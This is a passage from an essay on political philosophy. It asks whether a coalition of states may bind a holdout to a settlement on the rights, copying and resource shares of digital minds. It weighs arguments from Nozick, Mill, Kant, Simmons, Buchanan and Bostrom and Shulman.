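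The community might object that inspectors would end its privacy. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. The 2012 guidelines on isolated peoples make a comparable compromise by allowing permanent monitoring without contact. The community would still have to trust whoever built the inspector, although publishing the inspector's source code would help.

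The Inter-American Court also distinguished between a group's wishes and those of its members. It accepted that officials could not return the two kidnapped sisters to the forest, because that would endanger the girls and their people. But it held that the state should have listened to the sisters when deciding where and how they would live, and should have tried to keep them together.

### When the community itself is digital

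Some digital minds might reject the settlement because they see clause 3, which limits copying, as a limit on having children, or because humans fixed the terms before those minds existed. The 1966 covenants do not define a "people", and a group of digital minds with a shared history and its own institutions might resemble one. But the states that wrote the covenants were thinking only of humans, so a court would have to read the word much more broadly than they intended. If it did, the covenants' protection of a people's means of subsistence would presumably cover electricity and hardware, and a government could not cut off the minds' power to make them accept the terms.

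It would be hard to know what a community of digital minds wanted, because its members could copy themselves before a vote. Suppose 1,000 minds are to vote on leaving a state, and 400 are in favour. If each of the 400 first makes two copies of itself, and the copies vote the same way, the supporters win by 1,200 to 600. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

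A company could also exploit this by making ten million copies of one cheerful, compliant worker and presenting their unanimous vote against clause 1 as the will of a people. Under a theory that lets any capable majority secede, the company might in effect acquire its own country. Buchanan's theory would be harder to abuse, because the copies would have to show that they had suffered a serious injustice, which a unanimous vote would not prove.

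One safeguard would be to count only minds that existed before the dispute began. Another would be to make each group of copies share one vote, an idea that Shulman and Bostrom raise for people who duplicate themselves. But two copies that had lived separately for a century might disagree about everything, and it would be unfair to make them share a vote just because they were once identical.

The 150 members should be as suspicious of minds that support the settlement as of minds that object, since developers may have built them to support it. A small group of objectors might be the only one whose opinion nobody had designed. That would be a good reason to hear the group's case before dismissing its objection as a malfunction, though it would not entitle the group to a veto.

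### What the community can refuse, clause by clause

Suppose the community is an indigenous people with its own land in one of the 150 states. Under clause 1, it could refuse to create digital minds, house them or work with them, and its members could go on believing that no machine is conscious, but it could not mistreat any digital minds it did keep. If it owned computers capable of running them, the government could insist on some form of inspection. Without such computers, it would have little reason to worry about inspection, but it would give up whatever digital workers could have done for it, including medical research and care.

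The community could not veto clause 2, because asteroids are neither its land nor its means of subsistence. It could decline its own share of the human tenth, giving up a fortune that might be enormous. The government should keep that share in reserve instead of dividing it among other citizens, because the people who refused it could change their minds and their grandchildren will have had no say in the decision.

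Clause 3 would require nothing of a community without digital minds. A community that had them could not claim an exemption, because copies made on its land could spread anywhere within minutes. A community made up of digital minds would bear much more of the burden, and it could reasonably demand a say in setting the limits and a quota large enough to replace members it lost.

The duty to pay under clause 4 falls on the government, which could tax the community as it taxes everyone else. It could not raise the money by taking what the community lives on, and under the *Saramaka* ruling it would need the community's consent for a large mine on its land. Members who refused to pay an ordinary tax would risk the usual penalties and would probably lose sympathy for their stronger claims.

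The community could also lose influence by refusing to talk. In a case about Colombia's U'wa people, the Inter-American Court said that when a people declines to take part in a good-faith consultation, its refusal counts as disagreement, but the state has met its duty to consult. The Court made an exception for isolated peoples because officials may not approach them at all. A community that already deals with its government would not qualify. If it boycotted talks over a small project that did not need its consent, the government could go ahead, and the community would lose its chance to change the plans.

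## The moral arguments for binding those who never agreed

If the Security Council ordered the objector to limit copying, the objector could obey and still ask what gave the Council's members the right to rule it. Most holdouts have not agreed to be ruled, so the right can't rest on their consent. The American philosopher A. John Simmons thinks that hardly any government has a right to obedience, because hardly anyone has truly consented to one. Other philosophers have looked for grounds that don't depend on agreement. Even Robert Nozick, a libertarian who sympathised with people who refuse, concluded that a majority may forbid them certain things if it compensates them.

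### Nozick's independents

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined people living without a state. Each has rights against violence and theft, and may punish anyone who violates them. Punishing violators alone is dangerous, so people hire protective associations, and one association comes to dominate each area. A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to join. He suggests that this might have happened in North America if settlers had not forced Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the settlers' society.

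The independents go on enforcing their own rights, including against the association's clients. Suppose one of them thinks a client stole his horse, decides the case by reading tea leaves, and sets out to punish the client. The association could wait and demand compensation if he turned out to be wrong, but by then the client might be dead. Nozick argues it may stop him first. Punishing people violates their rights unless they are guilty, so someone who knows this may not punish them without finding out, from the best feasible position, whether they are guilty. The tea-leaf reader hasn't done this, so he acts wrongly even if the client did steal the horse.

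On this view anyone may stop an unreliable punisher, so the association claims no special authority. It has a monopoly in practice because only it is strong enough to act on its own opinion of which methods are reliable. But its size gives it no rights beyond those its members transferred to it. Nozick denies that anyone gains a right to do something when "51 percent or 85 percent or whatever" of the others agree. By that reasoning, 150 states have no more right to rule the objector than any one of them has.

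### What the association owes them

Once the association has stopped the independents, they can no longer deter its clients from wronging them. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid an action that only might cause harm, to make themselves safer, must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. His example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anybody. Banning him from driving makes other people safer but leaves him without a car in a society that depends on cars, so they owe him his taxi fares, minus what he would have spent on petrol and insurance. The principle doesn't require them to compensate someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

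This can be less than full compensation, which Nozick defines as enough to leave a person no worse off than if the other party had not acted. Suppose neighbours stop a manufacturer from using a dangerous process. He loses his most profitable option, but if he has other ways to make a living, he is no worse off than most people and the neighbours owe him nothing.

The association's cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price if they could not otherwise afford it. Everyone in the area then has access to protection, and the association has become what Nozick calls a minimal state. The independents may decline the protection, but they still can't punish clients by methods the association considers unreliable.

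Clause 3 of the example settlement, the limit on copying minds, resembles the driving ban. The objector might have copied minds for a century without harming anyone, so members that stopped it for their own safety would owe it compensation for the disadvantage. They would owe nothing to a state that had no use for the copies and threatened to make a billion only so that others would pay it not to. Nozick compares someone who sells this kind of restraint to a blackmailer, whose victims would be just as well off if he didn't exist.

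Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that society may owe compensation to an AI that it restricts for public safety, and that the case for compensation is strongest once the danger has passed. People could save a copy of the AI in the meantime so that it could receive the compensation later.

### Objections to Nozick's argument

A right can mean that other people need your permission, or only that they must pay you if they act without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick switches between the two. He begins by saying that nobody may use people without their consent, but gives the independents little more than a claim to payment. When he later attacks redistribution, he requires permission again. If payment is enough to justify stopping the independents, then protecting people might be enough to justify taxing them for it,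 which Nozick did not want to allow. The 150 could defend clause 4 the same way, by arguing that they may take the objector's money because they offer it the benefits of the common fund in return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether the association may stop everyone who acts wrongly. Someone who decides guilt by reading tea leaves acts wrongly even if he happens to punish the right man, but it doesn't follow that others may use force against him unless he has violated somebody's rights. Nozick wasn't sure that a guilty person has any right to be judged by a reliable procedure.

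*Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* points out that Nozick assumes associations have territories. Clients and independents could come into conflict over any distance, so he needs to explain why an association's responsibilities stop at a border. Digital minds make this problem hard to ignore, because a company can run them on the other side of the world as easily as next door.

### Preventing harm to others

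John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If digital minds can suffer, this principle supports clause 1, the ban on cruelty and forced labour, because a state that torments them is harming others. Nozick agrees that anyone may help an unwilling victim. The argument doesn't depend on a treaty or majority support, and it applies to the community inside a member state as much as to the objector.

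The argument from harm doesn't cover clause 2, the division of space. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss without wronging them. A holdout that gets to an asteroid first may likewise disappoint its rivals, but it hasn't harmed them in Mill's sense unless they already had a claim to the asteroid.

The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the harm principle no longer settles disputes, because both sides now claim harm. The members could defend clause 3 by pointing to the danger of a vast army of copies, and the objector could point to the good lives the limit would prevent. Someone has to weigh these harms and judge how likely they are. Nozick admitted that his own tradition had no principled way to say how large a risk must be before it violates anyone's rights. The case for clause 3 is therefore good if uncontrolled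 copying seriously endangers everyone, but it weakens as the danger becomes more speculative.

### Kant's duty to leave a lawless condition

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to submit to common laws, and may force one another to do so. Without such laws, even well-meaning people would each act on their own judgement about what belonged to whom, and nobody would have to accept anyone else's. Property would be provisional until a common authority existed to settle disputes.

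A state that claims an asteroid, for example, is telling every other state to keep off. It is hard to see how such an announcement could create a duty for the others, whether it comes from one state or 150. On Kant's reasoning, the members and the objector both need a body that can decide between them, and the objector can't avoid that need by promising to take only what it considers fair.

Kant himself did not think that states could rightfully force one another into such a body. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that they already have lawful constitutions of their own and have outgrown the right of others to coerce them into a wider one. He recommended a voluntary league instead. His argument gives the objector a reason to negotiate but does not entitle the 150 to force the objector to join.

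Simmons rejects the argument even for individuals. He asks why others may force someone to join anything if that person already respects everybody's rights. He also notes that a general duty to support just institutions is not a duty to support any particular one. If the permanent member set up a rival fund with decent courts, a duty to leave the lawless condition would not determine which of the two the objector had to join. A Kantian could reply that having two authorities claim the same asteroid is as lawless as having none, but that is a reason to merge them rather than to obey the larger one.

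### Fair play and the public-address system

If the 150 limit copying and the world becomes safer, the objector enjoys the safety without giving anything up. Many people would call this unfair. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under rules that benefit everyone, those who have benefited owe them the same restraint. John Rawls later developed the idea.

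Nozick answered with a story about a neighbourhood that finds a public-address system. Each of your 364 neighbours agrees to spend one day a year playing records and telling stories over it, and they put your name on the list too. You sometimes open your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, because you might have preferred no broadcasts at all to losing a day. Requiring that your benefits outweigh your burden would help, but he still objects that you might gain far less than your neighbours do, or might be refusing in order to persuade them to broadcast something else. A holdout that wants nobody to build conscious machines is in much the same position, because joining the settlement would help entrench a policy it opposes.

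Simmons accepts the principle of fair play, but only for people who accept a benefit rather than merely receive it. In one of his examples, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and then takes water from it at night, so he owes them a share of the work. People who can't avoid a benefit owe nothing unless they take it willingly and think it worth the burden of contributing. So the objector would owe a contribution if it borrowed from the common fund, but not for living in a world that other states had made safer.

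The political theorist George Klosko replies that some goods, such as national defence, are so necessary that we can presume everyone wants them. This argument might justify binding the objector to clause 3 if copying threatened the objector's own survival, but it would not justify making the objector pay for purposes it rejects.

### Standards for institutions, and the value of consent

In 2006 Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for international institutions that falls between unanimous consent and world democracy. An institution must not commit serious injustices, must do more good than the feasible alternatives, and must largely live up to its own aims and procedures. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must be open enough for outsiders to examine and challenge what it does. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who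 disagree about justice still need institutions, so an institution that meets these conditions can have a right to make rules that some people think are unjust.

The objector could use this standard to complain about specific practices such as secret accounts or a ban on critics. But Buchanan and Keohane identify serious injustice by looking to the least controversial human rights, and the dispute here is about whether digital minds have any rights. The members would say their institution was preventing atrocities, while the objector would say it was taking from people to give to machines.

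Thomas Christiano, a philosopher who defends state consent, would let states negotiate a treaty's terms and refuse them, because an institution can perform well without giving everyone a fair say. But when a goal is morally urgent, he thinks a state that refuses needs a reason that others can take seriously, and that it should contribute in some other way.

Lawyers have had a similar argument about global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach every country whether or not it contributes. In "Against Consent" (2012), Andrew Guzman argued that requiring every state's agreement protects the status quo. A few states that would lose from a treaty can block it even if it would greatly benefit the world, and states that would gain are tempted to stay out and rely on others' contributions. The winners could in theory compensate the losers, but then each loser has a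 reason to exaggerate its losses. Nico Krisch found in 2014 that consent has survived in much of formal treaty law, but that powerful states often get round it through informal bodies and unilateral action.

If Krisch is right, a holdout that insists on consent may only drive strong states to act outside treaties, where it has even less influence. But Benedict Kingsbury argued in 1998 that legal sovereignty is one of the few protections weak states have against strong ones, and that removing it without a replacement would make inequality worse. A small state's refusal is sometimes the only thing it can bargain with. Majority rule would take away that bargaining power, while the permanent members of the UN Security Council would keep their vetoes and armies.

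### Digital minds never agreed either

If digital minds are conscious, a holdout also rules over beings that never agreed to its rule. Humans alone made its laws, which decide who owns the digital minds' hardware and who may delete them. Refusing the settlement keeps digital minds under those laws. A government that objects to the settlement because nobody may rule others without their consent therefore has to explain why it may rule digital minds without theirs.

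This weakens the holdout's case but does little to strengthen the members' own. They too would be setting the digital minds' share and limiting their copying without asking the minds. A mind cannot consent before it exists, and its makers may have designed it to agree afterward. Children also have no say in the laws they are born under, and most people conclude that adults owe them special care and, eventually, a vote. The 150 could similarly promise to renegotiate with digital minds once independent advocates had confirmed that the minds could speak for themselves.

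Bostrom and Shulman think people should prefer to create minds whose wishes do not sharply conflict with those of the existing population, so that an agreement acceptable to all remains possible. Creating such minds would probably make a settlement more peaceful.

Some philosophers think that a fair agreement may reflect each side's bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom note that if humans had great power over digital minds, such a theory might entitle humans to a similarly large share of resources, but they warn that this reasoning comes close to "might makes right". Humans would also be unwise to rely on it, since it would favour digital minds once they became the stronger side.

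### Binding people who think nobody is there

If digital minds are not conscious, the holdout would lose resources to machines that do not benefit from them. Experts disagree about machine consciousness and may continue to. In his later work, Rawls held that governments should use force only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, which seems to protect a holdout that reasonably doubts that digital minds are conscious. But the disagreement is partly about who the citizens are. If digital minds count as citizens, a law that lets owners torment them has to be acceptable to them too, and leaving them out assumes that they don't count. Many slave owners sincerely disagreed with abolitionists, and few people now think this gave them a right to keep slaves.

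Principles of equal treatment don't solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary for the research group Arb, points out that someone could accept this principle and still deny that digital minds have interests, by holding that only biological neurons can produce consciousness. Some philosophers of mind hold views that seem to imply this.

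Nozick's rule about the tea-leaf reader may be more useful here. A state that knows it would be wrong to force a program to work unless the program is unconscious should first find out, as well as it can, whether it is. The rule also applies to the 150, who would wrong the objector if they took its property for beneficiaries that don't exist. Nozick doubted that any further procedure would settle a dispute between two groups that each think their own procedures reliable and the other's very dangerous, because each might prefer a fight to a decision against it.

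One argument for binding a holdout compares expected harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a holdout sees a 1% chance that its programs are conscious, and that forcing them to work would do 5,000 units of harm if they are. The expected harm is 50 units, so a ban that does the holdout 20 units of harm looks justified. But with enough programs, the same calculation would justify taking nearly everything from humans on a one-in-a-billion chance that the programs are conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that precautions should start only when the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility, and should then be proportionate, with panels of ordinary citizens helping to decide what is proportionate.

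On Birch's approach, the members could justify a ban on cruelty long before they could justify handing over asteroids. If software feels nothing, people would give up very little by agreeing not to torture it. A ban on forced labour is harder to justify, because a country's whole economy might depend on programs that never agreed to work, and its government could reasonably ask for better evidence before ending the practice.

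### Reversal, insurance and a guaranteed minimum

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, and doubters would have less to complain about if the members could undo a mistake. The members could hold an unused asteroid in trust and give it back later. But once digital minds were living on its energy, taking it back might kill them, and the case for taking it back would rest on a theory of consciousness that could be wrong. Nobody can undo suffering, so there is reason to ban cruelty immediately even if every transfer of property is temporary. Until the members are more confident about who is conscious, they should also avoid what Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots, AIs that would enforce an agreement permanently.

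The members could also offer the objector insurance, promising to repay it if digital minds turned out not to be conscious. Suppose the objector gives up 20 units and is 95% sure that digital minds are not conscious. A promise to repay all 20 seems to be worth 19 units to it, but the members will pay only once someone has established that it was right. If the objector sees only a one-in-ten chance of that happening, the promise is worth 1.9 units. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what evidence counts and who judges it. Bostrom and Shulman think that, before anyone knows the answer, both sides have grounds to support a more reliable way of settling such questions, since each expects to be proved right.

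A guaranteed minimum would limit the damage from a mistake in either direction. People in holdout states would keep enough for a good life, and any mind with a realistic chance of being conscious would be protected from torture. Objectors could still complain that nobody had asked them, and the minimum wouldn't settle how to divide the rest. But a war over the surplus would be much harder to justify than a war over survival. A minimum and an immediate ban on cruelty seem more useful than insurance, because both would work even if scientists never settled whether digital minds are conscious.

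### A holdout with 100, 80 or 95 units

Suppose, using invented figures, that a holdout would have 100 units of resources if there were no settlement anywhere, 80 if the members impose one, and 95 if they also pay it 15 in compensation. The other states together gain 60 before paying any compensation.

| Ground for binding the holdout | With 80 units | With 95 units |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (Simmons) | Not justified | Not justified unless it agrees |
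| Full compensation (Nozick) | 20 units short | 5 units short |
| Compensation for disadvantage only (Nozick) | Probably not enough | Enough if the missing 5 were only extra profit from a risky activity |
| Preventing harm (Mill) | Justified if the lost 20 came from harming others | The same, and the 15 was a gift |
| Leaving lawlessness (Kant) | Depends on whether a fair common authority set the terms, and gives no right to force a state | The same |
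| Fair play (Hart and Rawls, as Nozick amends it) | No duty, because it loses overall | No duty, for the same reason |
| Institutional standards (Buchanan and Keohane) | Possible if the institution meets them | Easier to defend |
| Global public goods (Guzman) | Worthwhile overall, since others gain 60 | Same total gain, more fairly shared |

The members could also pay the holdout 21 units. It would then have 101 and a reason to agree, and the members would still be 39 better off. If they can afford to buy its consent, it is hard to see why they should impose the settlement and leave it with 95. They might answer that the holdout would demand 59 units instead of 21. Nozick holds that people who sell something useful may bargain over the price, but people who are only giving up a danger to others need receive no more than their losses. On that view, the members could refuse to bargain over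 clause 3, but they would not have the same justification for refusing over clause 4.

The answer changes if some of the resources were unowned. Suppose 30 of the 100 units would have come from asteroids that belonged to nobody, and the holdout's fair share of those 30 units was 10. The holdout then had a right to only 80 units, so the settlement takes nothing that belonged to it, and the members owe it no compensation. It would still have no duty to cooperate under fair play, because it would only break even.

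The result depends entirely on the figure of 10, which theories of property would set differently. Nozick allowed people to take unowned things as long as nobody ended up worse off than if they had stayed open to all, so a state that reached the asteroids first might be entitled to all 30 units. The philosopher Hillel Steiner gives everyone an equal claim to natural resources, so the holdout's share would depend on how many claimants there were, including whether digital minds counted.

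Fair shares are still the best argument for clause 2, because nobody made the asteroids. Even a libertarian might accept a version of it. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, reports Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments count against schemes that keep correcting what people own, but not against a single initial division of nature. The members could therefore divide the unclaimed asteroids once and let everyone trade freely afterwards, instead of taking property back whenever the ratio moved away from 90/10. The 90% share would still need its own justification, based on how many digital minds there are and what they need.

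### Why the payments in clause 4 need the most justification

Clause 4 takes a share of what a state has already produced. A holdout that doesn't contribute to the fund harms nobody by keeping its money, and it isn't taking anything that was unowned. Its refusal would make the fund smaller but wouldn't ruin it. Some public goods, such as limits on copying, do fail if one country refuses, just as the eradication of smallpox would have failed if one country had let the disease spread.

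The members could justifiably bill the objector for services it chose to use, and demand compensation for digital minds it had forced to work, if the minds were conscious. It is less clear who should pay for inspecting its data centres. The objector should pay if inspectors went in because companies there were tormenting minds. But if they went in only to reassure the members that the objector was not copying too much, Nozick's principle suggests that the members should pay for much of the inspection themselves.

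A general contribution is harder to justify than any of these. The fund would have to pay for something the objector also needs, the benefit to the objector would have to exceed its cost, and the objector should have a vote on how the members spend the money. Even then, Simmons would say it owes nothing unless it accepts the benefits. The members could reasonably offer it a seat on the fund's board before asking for anything. If it declined, they could charge it for what it used but would have a poor case for taking a percentage of everything it produced.
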